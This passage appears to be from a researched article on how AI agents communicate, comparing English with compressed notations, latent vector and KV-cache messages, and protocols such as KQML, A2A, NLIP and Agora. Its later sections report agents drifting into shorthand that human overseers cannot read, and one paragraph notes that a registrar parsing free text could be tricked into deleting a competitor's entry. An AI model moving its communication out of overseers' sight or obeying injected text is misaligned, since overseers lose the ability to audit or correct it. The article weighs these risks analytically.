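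The savings may not have come from the structure. The AutoForm instructions asked for brevity, while the English instructions told agents to "actively share and discuss" what they knew. Chen and colleagues also tested a format based on KQML, a formal agent language from the 1990s. Its labels and brackets take tokens too, and it used more tokens than English on all three datasets. On one of them, two GPT-4 agents used 145 tokens in English, 314 in the KQML format, 346 in a JSON version of it, and 115 in formats they chose themselves.

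*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found that AutoForm made conversations between small Llama models 38 to 52% longer than in ordinary English, while EcoLANG's instructions made them 23 to 45% shorter.

Structure may be more useful for plans than for conversation. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes CodeAgents, a system that improved accuracy and saved tokens by replacing prose plans with pseudocode. The survey presents this as evidence that prose carries unnecessary grammar and rhetoric. But pseudocode also forces the planner to state conditions and loops explicitly, which could explain the better accuracy.

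### Compressed text

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), models compressed text with no regard for human readers. The result, called BabelTele, mixes languages, symbols and emoji. Two agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro used 39% fewer tokens with BabelTele and kept 96.6% of their original score. When Gemini worked with GPT-5.4, the pair used 44% fewer tokens and kept 99.7% of its score.

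Readable English can achieve much of the same saving. In a test of agents' memory for past conversations, the original text took 2,820 tokens per question and gave 64.8% accuracy. An English summary took 1,366 tokens and gave 61.1%, while BabelTele took 1,382 and gave 62.5%. BabelTele, which gives up readability, was only 1.4 points more accurate than the summary at about the same length, although Zhu and colleagues report a larger advantage over summaries under heavier compression.

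Models can need more reasoning to understand heavily compressed text. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, a DeepSeek model generated an average of 473 reasoning tokens with the original passages and answered 94.4% correctly. With versions compressed by Kimi, it generated 2,493 reasoning tokens and answered only 69.6% correctly. Kimi scored 68.7% on its own compressed text, so it had probably left out too much rather than invented a code that only it could read. DeepSeek scored 90.2% with versions compressed by GPT-5.4.

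*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when agents compress their own working histories. In one set of tests, some methods used about a third of the tokens but took 20 to 80% longer than running without compression. Counting only the tokens in messages can therefore be misleading. *Telegraph English* (2026) calculates that using a shorthand throughout a five-step process would cut 4,000 tokens to about 1,600, but this is a worked example that doesn't account for extra reasoning.

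Text that looks shorter may not contain fewer tokens. Lee compared 198 English messages with versions in compact notation. The compact versions used 9.5% fewer tokens with DeepSeek's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) but 5.6% more with Anthropic's. Common English words often have a token of their own, while unusual symbols may need several. If two companies' agents switch to shorthand, one company may save money while the other pays more.

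The agents also have to agree on the shorthand, which Lee includes in a formula for the number of turns needed to recover the cost:

*N = C_neg / (s − v · r)*

Here *C_neg* is the overhead of agreeing on the notation, *s* is the saving per turn, *v* is the probability that an agent breaks the notation's rules, and *r* is the overhead of repairing the mistake. If repairs use up more than the notation saves, the notation gives no net saving, however long the conversation.

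In Lee's simulated purchasing negotiations, compact notation saved about 5% per turn, and agents would have needed roughly 20 to 70 turns to offset the overhead of agreeing on it. The English conversations averaged 17.6 turns. Agents agreed on a notation in 121 of 135 conversations but reached a deal in only nine. Agents that used English throughout reached one deal in 118 conversations, so the task was too hard for these models, and the results can't show whether the notation interfered with bargaining.

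### HyLaT: one set of training data, three kinds of message

HyLaT replaces an agent's written explanation with six vectors but keeps its final answer in text. The paper compares HyLaT with text-only and latent-only agents trained on the same data, so it is the closest test here of the effect of the medium itself.

Each training example has a question, a written explanation and a short answer. The model learns to write the explanation and answer in the normal way. It also learns to produce six vectors, by feeding its last hidden state back in as input, and then write the answer. At the token just before the answer, such as "is" in "My answer is A", training pushes the model's hidden states towards those it has after writing the full explanation, so that the vectors can stand in for the explanation. A second training stage uses conversations between agents to teach each agent to read the others'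 vectors.

The text-only agents learned to write both the explanation and the answer. The latent-only agents sent vectors until the last round, when they added a text answer. In the tests, three agents discussed each question over two rounds. Mou and colleagues used 300 questions from each of eight benchmarks, five of which the training data had covered. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with tokens and time per question.

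| Model and measure | Text only | Latent only | HyLaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters: familiar benchmarks | 69.1 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| New benchmarks | 40.6 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Tokens; seconds | 505; 5.5 | 57; 0.7 | 72; 1.5 |
| Llama, 3 billion: familiar benchmarks | 79.2 | 81.5 | 82.9 |
| New benchmarks | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Tokens; seconds | 749; 12.8 | 57; 1.2 | 72; 2.5 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion: familiar benchmarks | 66.2 | 64.2 | 66.7 |
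| New benchmarks | 38.3 | 38.4 | 40.0 |
| Tokens; seconds | 545; 10.1 | 46; 0.8 | 66; 2.4 |

HyLaT was much more efficient with every model, but no medium was consistently more accurate. HyLaT's clearest lead over text was 3.7 points, with the larger Llama model on familiar benchmarks, but that lead disappeared on new ones. With the smaller Llama model, text was 2.3 points ahead on new benchmarks. Most of the other gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

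The agents achieved much of the saving without latent messages. Before training, the smaller Llama agents used 1,248 tokens per question in ordinary English and averaged 49.5% accuracy across all eight benchmarks. Training them to communicate in text cut this to 505 tokens and raised accuracy to 58.4%. Replacing the explanations with vectors then saved another 433 tokens, with accuracy at 57.8%.

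When Mou and colleagues removed the short text answers from the first round without retraining HyLaT, accuracy fell from 57.8% to 50.3%. The same model scored 56.9% when it wrote everything out in text, using 639 tokens. The latent-only agents, trained without text in the first round, scored 56.2%.

The experiment holds the data constant but not the whole training method, because only HyLaT learned to match hidden states across the two versions of a response. It also has no mismatched-message control, so it doesn't establish that receivers used what was in the vectors. In the second round, agents attended heavily to one another's vectors, but Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the vectors influenced the answers. Adding moderate random noise to the vectors barely changed accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the text answers, which the noise left intact, but accuracy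 would also have stayed about the same if the vectors mattered little.

The only single agent in the comparison had no extra training, so some of the trained teams' advantage over it may come from the training rather than from communication. The models were very small by current standards. HyLaT also does not yet run on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models efficiently, so text-only agents might make up some of the speed difference in practice.

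### Redundancy as protection against misreading

Repeating information in a message gives the reader a chance to notice mistakes. If the planner writes "Retry three times, so four attempts in total", the coder can check the numbers against each other. If the planner writes only "r3", the coder might take it to mean three attempts in total and would have nothing in the message to check that against. The network delivers both strings exactly, so the extra words help catch mistakes in writing and reading.

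Some of the results above fit this argument. GPT-3.5's very short messages led to worse answers, and compressed passages made models reason longer and answer less accurately. Lee also cites Kutschka and Geiger, who found that compact notation can increase total token use by 8 to 11% over JSON because agents have to repeat calls after parsing failures.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of redundancy, since a very short message may also lack necessary information. EcoLANG removed a lot of wordiness without making the simulations less accurate, so not every extra word prevents errors. But its agents only had to express opinions, and a misread opinion does less damage than a misread instruction. The case for redundancy is strongest for details that are easy to confuse and harmful to get wrong, where a few extra tokens can help prevent mistakes.

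### Writing as a way of reasoning

Each token passes through the same fixed number of layers, so a model can apply more computation to a problem by generating more tokens. It can also use what it has already written as input for the next step. A planner might find that a slow bank is causing payment failures only while explaining the symptoms. If it could send only "retry payment ×3", it would have to find the solution before it began to write.

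Tran and Kiela's single agents, for example, did much better with 500 thinking tokens than with 100. But that reasoning need not be in prose. Chen and colleagues found that three models working alone gained about two to five points on average when told to reason in formats such as tables, lists or logical expressions.

Many current models can reason privately before they write a message, so a short message doesn't necessarily mean less reasoning. Shortening messages is more likely to reduce reasoning when models can reason only in the messages, as in Lee's negotiations, where every model had private reasoning turned off.

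HyLaT provides mixed evidence. Producing six vectors takes six extra runs of the model, so the agents still do some computation before answering, but far less than if they wrote an explanation. Accuracy did not fall on familiar benchmarks, but on new ones the smaller Llama model did better with text than with HyLaT. Training may have taught the models to solve familiar kinds of questions in fewer steps, which would explain the difference. That explanation isn't fully convincing, though, because the Qwen model did better with HyLaT on the same new benchmarks.

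A short message can also leave its readers with more reasoning to do. If shorthand saves the planner 500 tokens but makes each of five coders generate 200 more to work out what it means, the team generates 500 more tokens than it would have with plain English.

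## English as a common language between unlike systems

The overhead of English may be justified if it lets systems work together that otherwise couldn't. A compatibility layer is an interface kept so that unlike parties can work together, even though each loses something by using it. English fits this definition well when the planner has to ask the bank's agent, which another company built on another model, why payments are slow. It fits poorly when the planner and the coder run the same model, because the planner could give the coder its KV cache instead.

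English connects AI systems with each other as well as with people, whom Zhou and colleagues have in mind when they call natural language human-facing. It connects one company's model with another's, and this year's version of a model with last year's, whose hidden states may differ even if the two have nearly the same name. It also connects agents with the manuals, tools, error messages and logs they work with. A planning agent and a coding agent that exchanged only vectors would still have to read the bug report, and next year's agents would need a record they could read.

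A compatibility layer can be indispensable even if no person ever looks at it. *Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication* (Verma, Bertino and colleagues, 2026) compares English with an old convention of computer networks. Some machines store a number's most significant byte first and others store it last, so programs convert numbers to one agreed order before sending them and to the receiving machine's order on arrival. The convention has nothing to do with human readers, but without it a machine of one kind would misread numbers from the other.

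A team of unlike agents would therefore still need English even if no people were on it. But this argument supports having a common medium, not necessarily English. Researchers spent more than a decade trying to design a better medium for software agents.

### KQML and FIPA

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a US government-funded project that began around 1990. Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, describe its messages as a typed wrapper around content in some other language. In KQML, the shop's coder might have asked the bank how long its server waits before giving up:

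```
(ask-one
  :sender      coder
  :receiver    bank-server
  :content     (TIMEOUT payments ?seconds)
  :language    LPROLOG
  :ontology    BANK-TERMS
  :reply-with  q17)
```

The first word, called the performative, gives the type of act, here a request for one answer. The bank would reply with a `tell` message marked `:in-reply-to q17`. KQML software ignored the content except to find where it ended, so the two agents also needed a common content language (LPROLOG) and a common ontology (BANK-TERMS). Without these, the bank's agent could identify the message as a question but could not interpret it.

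The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that started in 1996 and drew many early members from telecommunications, developed a similar language with a stricter formal meaning. FIPA (2002) gave its library of message types the status of a standard in December 2002. Labrou and Finin set out the definition of `inform`, which agent *i* uses to tell agent *j* that a statement *φ* is true. Before sending it, *i* must satisfy

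*B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)*

*B_i φ* means that *i* believes *φ*, *Bif_j φ* means that *j* believes either *φ* or its negation, and *Uif_j φ* means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. So if the planner informs the coder that the bank is slow, the planner must believe this and must not think that the coder already believes or leans either way. The message is intended to make the coder believe it too (*B_j φ*), but the standard doesn't guarantee this.

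An outsider can't tell whether an agent follows such a rule. The bank can read the planner's message but not the planner's beliefs, and many programs have no component identifiable as a belief. The rule also forbids some ordinary exchanges. A seller breaks it by repeating the agreed price to close a negotiation, because the buyer already knows the price. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, calls compliance "impossible" when a standard defines meaning by mental states.

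In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013), nine specialists who disagreed about much else agreed that FIPA's definitions did not suit open systems. They preferred to define messages by public commitments. An offer, for example, commits a merchant to deliver the goods if the customer pays, and anyone who sees the messages and the delivery can tell whether the merchant kept the commitment. The same approach works for English. If a coder writes "I have added the retry", others can easily check the claim by running the code, whereas it is hard to check whether the coder believes it.

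Uncheckable meanings were probably not the main reason adoption stayed low. Labrou and Finin blame much of the failure to interoperate on details outside the formal standard, such as how agents found one another, what names they used and how their software split up a message. Nearly every project wrote its own code for these. The logic behind the definitions was often impossible to compute efficiently, so programmers relied on intuition about what a message type meant. KQML and FIPA's language also couldn't be translated exactly into each other. KQML's `tell` required the sender to know that the receiver wanted the information, while FIPA's `inform` did not. In 2013, Chopra and colleagues described the field's impact as "somewhat muted".

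Agents that share English no longer need an agreed list of terms like BANK-TERMS. But English doesn't help them find each other or keep track of a task, and current protocols mostly address these two problems.

### A fixed envelope around free text

Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025, and IBM merged its competing protocol into it that August. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A. Huawei, for instance, uses it to connect the assistant in its phone operating system with the agents inside apps.

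*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four kinds of object. An agent card lists what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task has an identifier and a state, such as working, completed or waiting for input. A message contains text, structured data, raw bytes or a web address. An artifact is the finished product. In Ghumare's example, a client asks another agent to plan a toll-free route to an airport. Software handles the task's identifier and state, while a model interprets the request. Anthropic's coding teams divide the work similarly.

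Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists among its aims letting agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. An agent could in principle send a KV cache as raw bytes, but the receiver would need to know which model produced it, and companies may not want to share that.

The fixed part of A2A has already caused compatibility problems. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, changed several fields, and *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* warns that these changes break older clients. The request to avoid tolls would have meant the same in either version, but an agent that supports only 1.0 rejects a client using 0.3. Ghumare's solution is for the agent to advertise both versions.

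The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) specifies less. The standards organisation Ecma International (2025) published it on 10 December 2025 as five standards and a technical report. An NLIP message is a JSON object with a format, a subformat and the content, and it can include more parts in other formats. The formats include text, structured data, binary data and location, plus a "generic" one for private formats that both sides support.

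Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025) requires every conforming endpoint to support English text. If an agent receives code in a programming language it doesn't support, it should say so in text. Two agents that share a better private format may use it, but each can rely on English with an unfamiliar agent, as one would expect of a compatibility layer. But NLIP also covers conversations between people and agents, so the requirement does not show that agents communicating only with each other would use English.

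### Upgrading one end at a time

Verma and colleagues, several of whom worked on NLIP, argue for natural language in a February 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Their argument applies even when no human reads the messages. With an ordinary interface, both ends must use the same data structure, so changing it at one end can break the other. If the ends exchange natural language instead, each can use a model to translate the text into its own internal structure.

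Verma and colleagues give the example of a registrar, a service that keeps a directory of agents. Suppose a coding agent registers by writing "I am running on host shop-7 on port 1430." The registrar stores addresses as URLs, so its model turns the sentence into `http://shop-7:1430`. Later, the registrar's developers replace the URL with separate fields for host, port and protocol. The coding agent can keep sending the same sentence, and only the registrar's translation changes. If messages had a fixed structure, Verma and colleagues say, every agent that uses the registrar would need an update.

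That overstates how hard the traditional approach is. The registrar's developers could keep accepting the old structure and write a short program to convert it, much as an A2A agent can support two versions. With natural language, they don't have to write and maintain such programs, but the registrar has to run a model for each registration.

The sentence also doesn't specify a protocol. The registrar's model had to assume `http` to build the URL, and it must assume the same to fill in the new field. If the coder uses an encrypted connection, the entry is wrong. Verma and colleagues recommend that the registrar describe its stored record in words and the agent compare the description with its own settings. This could catch the error, but it adds another message and more model calls, and it works only if the agent notices the discrepancy.

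They also concede that the parties need to agree on what a message must contain. A standard for registration might require the host, the port, the agent's owner and the provider of its security certificate, but leave the wording free. This is a smaller version of KQML's shared ontology. Agents that use natural language don't have to agree on field names and their arrangement, but a registrar that needs a new fact still has to get it from every agent.

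The draft reports that NLIP added little or no overhead and often outperformed a traditional interface for registration, but gives no figures. Its security section is one sentence, which says that the proposal should not affect the security of the internet. This is too optimistic, because a registrar that uses a model to interpret free text could treat part of a registration as an instruction, for example to delete a competitor's entry. A program that accepts only a host name and a number doesn't have that weakness. Ecma's separate security standard for NLIP covers such attacks.

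### Agora: English for rare requests, routines for frequent ones

Running a model on every message is wasteful if agents make the same request thousands of times. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro et al., 2024) proposes Agora, a protocol in which agents start in natural language and switch to a method that needs less computation when a type of request becomes common.

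Suppose the shop's planner requests delivery times from a courier's agent every few minutes. The two agents first agree on a protocol document, a plain-text description of what each request and reply must contain. The planner labels later requests with the document's hash, a short code computed from its text, to show which description applies. Each agent can then have its model write a routine, an ordinary program that handles these messages without calling the model. If a routine fails or the planner has an unusual request, the agents can return to natural language.

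In a demonstration with 100 agents, 1,000 queries cost about $8 with Agora, compared with about $36 when the agents used only natural language. The saving depends on agents repeating the same kind of exchange. For example, if it cost 10 cents to agree on a document and write the routines, 2 cents to hold an exchange in natural language, and almost nothing to run the routines, the agents would break even after about five exchanges. Lee's test of negotiated shorthand, the closest later evidence, was less encouraging, partly because a model still had to write and read every message. Agora's routines avoid this, but they suit exchanges about delivery times better than open-ended bargaining.

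Agora partly supports both views of English. The agents do better without English for their most common messages, as the compatibility-layer view predicts. But they need it to negotiate the protocols that replace it and to handle anything those protocols don't cover. Newcomers can learn a protocol by reading its document, whereas outsiders usually can't understand private codes.

### Translating one model's cache for another

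Latent messages would be a more serious rival to English as a common medium if one model could read another's. Cache-to-Cache, which failed to carry invented facts in the audit described earlier, was an attempt at this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues have had more success with what they call dense latent communication. (This is a different Chen from the one who developed AutoForm.)

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, train an adapter that converts the sender's KV cache into one the receiver can use. The sender reads its input and writes nothing. Models mark a token's position by rotating its key vectors, and the rotation may differ between models, so the adapter first undoes the sender's rotation. It then matches layers by relative depth. If the sender has 40 layers and the receiver 36, for example, the receiver's layer 18 gets its entries from the sender's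 layer 20. Within each layer, the keys and values come in groups. For each of the receiver's groups, one small network converts the keys and another converts the values, and a learned gate sets how strongly the group counts. Finally, the adapter applies the receiver's rotation.

Training has two phases. In the first, which takes 30,000 steps, both models read the same text, and the adapter learns to turn the sender's cache into the cache that the receiver computed for itself. If the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers compare only the positions where both have a token ending at the same character. In the second phase, which takes 2,000 steps, the adapter learns to produce caches that lead the receiver to reproduce correct worked solutions it wrote earlier, when it was given the right answers. In half of these examples, the receiver can't see the question and has to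 get it from the cache.

The researchers trained adapters for all six sender–receiver combinations of three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows percent accuracy when the 8-billion-parameter model sends to the 4-billion-parameter one. The second phase of training used questions like those in the first three benchmarks, but none like those in the last three.

| Benchmark | Receiver alone | Text, question visible | Cache, question visible | Text, question hidden | Cache, question hidden |
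|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 28.0 | 91.4 |
| MATH-500 | 44.2 | 63.2 | 83.4 | 69.4 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.2 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 23.7 | 93.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 65.0 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 25.2 | 77.1 |
| MedQA | 47.7 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 22.9 | 64.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 23.2 | 90.0 |

Across the six combinations, the cache beat text in 25 of 36 comparisons when the receiver could see the question. It won every time on the three kinds of question used in training and on OpenBookQA, but text won every time on MMLU-Redux and five times out of six on MedQA. When the question was hidden, the cache won 33 of 36.

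The hidden-question results show that the converted cache can carry a question's content from one model to another. Receivers solved 82 to 91% of the GSM8K arithmetic word problems from the converted cache, which they could not have done without knowing what the problems said. With Cache-to-Cache, they solved at most 2%.

These results are less convincing as evidence against text. The sender had only read the question, so the simplest text message would have been the question itself, which averages fewer than 200 tokens. A receiver given that message would be in the same position as one working alone, and the receiver scores much higher on MATH-500 with the cache than alone. But the 8-billion-parameter sender scores only 49.2% on MATH-500 by itself, so its reading of the question can hardly explain a score above 80%. The adapter's training on worked solutions is a likelier explanation, and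 the text teams had no equivalent training. Chen and colleagues do not report a control with mismatched messages, which would test this.

The text messages also worked strangely badly when the question was hidden. The Qwen3 teams scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice benchmarks, even though a sender that knows the answer can state it in one word. With written messages from Mistral-7B, a weaker sender from another developer, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 75.4% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly. The near-chance scores must therefore come from what the Qwen3 senders wrote or how the receivers handled it, not from a limit of English.

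Chen and colleagues also tested three agents on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two documents. Two senders each read one document before the question was asked, and the third agent had to combine the facts. With 8-billion-parameter senders and a 4-billion-parameter receiver, 56.0% of answers matched the correct one exactly. The same receiver scored 23.8% when it got the senders' full documents as labelled text, and 35.9% when it got all the documents in one ordinary prompt. Both text versions contained the same evidence, so the 12-point gap between them came from presentation. The adapter had trained for 5,000 steps on this task, and a receiver with similar practice at reading documents might have come closer to 56.0%.

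Another of their experiments supports the earlier finding that receivers make little use of a cache about a question they can already see. They passed caches between two copies of the 4-billion-parameter model and deleted all but 10 of the 288 groups. When the receiver could see the question, GSM8K accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 88.3%, and ten randomly chosen groups worked equally well. When the question was hidden, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

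### What portability would require

The converted caches took up 27 to 30 megabytes per question, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for the written messages. A one-gigabit connection could carry a cache in about a quarter of a second, so size alone need not rule caches out. Chen and colleagues estimate that when the question was visible, the pair in the table needed about a quarter as much computation with caches as with text. Their estimate excludes the adapter's computation and the transfer.

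Training is a bigger obstacle because each adapter works in only one direction between two particular models. For a Qwen3 receiver with 288 groups and vectors of 128 numbers, the networks that convert the keys and values have about 300 million parameters in total. A group of *n* models needs *n*(*n* − 1) adapters for every model to send to every other, or 90 for ten models. Replacing one of the ten with a new version means retraining 18 adapters. Verma and colleagues want to avoid this kind of dependence by letting each end upgrade separately.

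Results were also weaker between models from different developers, where a common medium matters most. Converted caches sent from Mistral-7B to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat text on all six benchmarks when the receiver could see the question. When the question was hidden, the receiver got only 65.0% of GSM8K problems right, and text did better on all three benchmarks that the adapter had not trained on. One pair of models can't show how well the method would work across the industry, but the drop on unfamiliar questions is a problem for agents that must handle any message an unknown agent sends.

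Developers could reduce the number of adapters by agreeing on one shared latent format. Each model would then need one adapter to write the format and one to read it, so ten models would need 20, and replacing a model would mean training only two. The format would itself be a compatibility layer, since messages would have to be converted at each end, and people could not read it. Developers would also have to agree on what the vectors mean and keep old versions working, and no model would have learned the format from ordinary training data, as models learn English.

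## What happens to English when agents write for one another

Agents that write to one another for long enough often change the English they learned in training. They shorten it, coin words, and give familiar words new meanings.

Suppose the planner and the coder in the online shop have handled twenty payment faults together. The planner may now write "pay r3" instead of "Retry the payment call up to three times". The agents may have coined "slowbank" for any fault that appears only when the bank's server is busy. They may also now use "clean" to mean that the refund tests pass, whatever the state of the other code.

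These changes cause different problems for an outsider. A reader who knows the job can often expand "pay r3". "Slowbank" is harder, but it looks unfamiliar, so the reader knows to ask about it. "Payments.py is clean" looks like ordinary English, so someone who hasn't seen the agents' earlier messages will probably misread it without noticing.

### Facebook's negotiating programs

The best-known case of drift is older than language-model agents. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes small neural networks that Facebook trained to bargain. Two negotiators had to divide five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and no division could give both negotiators all 10. They exchanged messages in ordinary text and then recorded the deal separately. If their records differed, neither scored anything.

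The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so the researchers trained them further with reinforcement learning, using simulated negotiations and rewarding good deals. In simplified form, each token that an agent had written received the credit

*γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)*

where *r* is the agent's final score, *μ* is its average score so far, *T* is the length of the conversation, *t* is the token's position and *γ* is 0.95. Positive credit makes the agent more likely to write that token again in similar circumstances. A token ten places before the end gets about 60% as much credit as the last one.

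The formula doesn't refer to English. If an agent happens to write an odd phrase before a good deal, it becomes more likely to repeat the phrase. A partner that is also learning may come to respond to the phrase in a way that leads to more deals, and then nothing in the formula favors a return to ordinary usage. This is the most likely reason that updating both agents led them away from human language, though Lewis and colleagues report only that it did.

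To prevent the drift, they trained one agent against a partner that had learned only from human negotiations and whose weights they held fixed. Odd phrases were then less likely to succeed, because the partner had learned only how people respond. They also gave the learning agent one update based on human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates.

The remedy worked well enough for the programs to bargain with people, few of whom seemed to realise they were dealing with a machine. But the trained agent had also adapted to its practice partner. On average, it outscored that partner 7.1 points to 4.2, but scored 4.3 against people, who scored 5.0. It reached a deal with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the version that had only learned to imitate.

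Newspapers turned the episode into a story about frightened engineers shutting down an AI with a secret language. The researchers had only changed the training, and SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts how one of them, Dhruv Batra, tried to correct the story.

Lewis and colleagues' networks had learned from only about 290,000 words of negotiation (estimated from the paper's averages), so their grasp of English was weak to begin with. A current language model has learned from trillions of words, and its English should be much harder to shift. The same incentive would remain, though, if developers trained two models together and rewarded them only for succeeding.

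### Drift under time pressure

Agents can also change their language while their weights stay fixed, by agreeing on shortcuts and keeping them in memory. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for studying how this happens.

In the main scenario of Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colors, falls ill on Earth. One agent can observe its symptoms but knows nothing about its anatomy. Another is a doctor who knows how to treat it but can't see it. They have to exchange symptoms and instructions, and the Veyru gets worse the longer they take to communicate. The agents repeat the task, so a convention from one rescue can save time in the next. The platform also includes a spot-the-differences game. In such games, each player has a picture the other can't see, and they find the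 differences by describing their pictures.

The agents started with ordinary human language and ended up with messages that people could not understand. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the agents' languages were compositional, which means that the meaning of an expression follows from its parts. If "pay r3" means three retries for payments and "ref" stands for refunds, a reader can work out "ref r2" without having seen it before. The languages were also morphologically productive, which means that agents could build new words by rule, as English speakers do when they add "un-" or "-able".

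Structure of this kind makes a language easier to learn, so a person who can't follow the messages at first might still learn to read them. New agents actively learned the languages from usage alone. Only strong models could create such a language, but weaker ones could learn it once it existed. So a private code need not exclude newcomers permanently if they see enough of it. A person with the same transcripts would have the same examples, but would read them far more slowly.

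Stengel-Eskin and colleagues identify three conditions as essential for a new language to develop: pressure to be efficient, strong models, and a "postmortem" stage in which the agents can agree on conventions. So talking to other machines was not enough on its own for their agents to develop one.

The need for a postmortem makes sense, because an abbreviation that the doctor misreads could waste more time than it saves. The agents in the Cat and Dog game described earlier had an exact signal but no chance to agree on its meaning, and they often failed. A postmortem gives agents that chance when no patient is waiting. It may also explain why invented notation looks better here than in Lee's purchasing negotiations, where Lee counted the tokens that agents spent agreeing on a notation. If the rescue time doesn't include the postmortem discussion, agents can set up shortcuts with almost no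 penalty.

Other experiments have found similar changes when developers limit message length or ask for brevity. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. Under tight limits, the models sometimes coined words and symbols on their own. When the researchers asked for a more efficient language, some of the languages the models produced were more concise than natural language, and models often understood them better than people did. The second finding shows what models can do on request, so it is weaker evidence of what they would do without being asked.

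*When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) selects among compact notations by how many correct answers they produce per token. The successful notations drop most of the narrative text but keep symbols for variables, subgoals, checks and operations. A symbol survives because it repeatedly helps the models reach correct answers, whether or not people find it meaningful. The paper does not present the notations as independent of human language, because the models had already learned English, mathematical notation and technical abbreviations from people.

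### Slang in the Emergence towns

Emergence, a New York company that develops AI agents, studied agents with much looser goals. It set up eight simulated towns with ten agents each and ran them for 16 days. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that seven towns each used a single model and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news, and nobody asked them to invent expressions.

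In the first days, the share of messages the researchers could not understand rose to about 55% in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek town and stayed below 5% for almost the whole run in the Qwen and Mistral towns. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day.

Some of the expressions had clear local meanings:

| Expression | Town | Meaning | Uses |
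|---|---|---|---|
| clean null | GPT | A verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |
| name-first | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by attaching one's name to it | 1,065 |
| cold read | Mixed | An independent check used to settle a dispute | 1,472 |

Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) describes the agents as using familiar words in unfamiliar ways, which fits all three. "Cold read" is the most misleading because in ordinary English it usually means performing a script without preparation. The agents also coined some new words, such as "forge-smith", which DeepSeek agents used for an agent that builds tools for others, according to SmarterArticles.

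The vocabulary suits the life of the towns. SmarterArticles points out that the agents had a reputation system and a working economy, which gave them frequent reason to talk about trust. Agents used the phrase "ledger remembers who" nearly 5,000 times to warn that the record would catch up with anyone who misbehaved. SmarterArticles traces the phrase to an agent running a Mistral model. If that agent lived in the all-Mistral town, one of the experiment's most popular expressions arose where people could read almost everything. Agents can evidently share a stock phrase without becoming hard to understand.

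The purpose of the unreadable messages is less clear. One Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Agents used "cold hands" for independent reviewers, so the sentence describes a document that improved with each of three reviews. SmarterArticles concludes from examples like this that the agents were compressing their messages, not writing in a secret code. Compression explains this example, but not every message. The researchers could not decipher "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted", and knowing that demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset helps only a little.

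*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) distinguishes the towns' compressed messages from those that relied on shared metaphors or used technical jargon with no clear referent. Jargon that refers to nothing in particular isn't an efficient code. If the agents couldn't have explained it either, it may have been little more than a style they copied from one another.

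Each model's own writing habits probably explain some of the differences between towns. All the towns had the same rules, yet the share of unreadable messages ranged from under 5% to about 55%. University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed, jargon-heavy English that Claude Code and similar agents use when writing to people. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at Waterloo, built a translator to help people read it. A Claude agent that writes this way to people may do the same in a simulated town without having adapted to the other agents.

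The percentages also depend on who was reading. Newcomers to a hospital ward or a trading floor would struggle with much of the staff's conversation too, so a human comparison would make the figures easier to interpret. Despite the newspaper headline, Baronchelli points out that nobody has shown that the agents deliberately hid their conversations or invented an entirely new language. Emergence ran each town only once, so it is hard to know which results would recur.

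That is a particular problem for the claim about mixed towns. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the Northeastern article, says that agents used less slang when different models took part. This could be because different models find it harder to settle on the same expressions, but it could also be a result of averaging. If the mixed town had equal numbers of agents from the six models with reported percentages, and mixing did not change how any of them wrote, about 29% of messages would be unreadable, well below the figures for Gemini, GPT and Claude.

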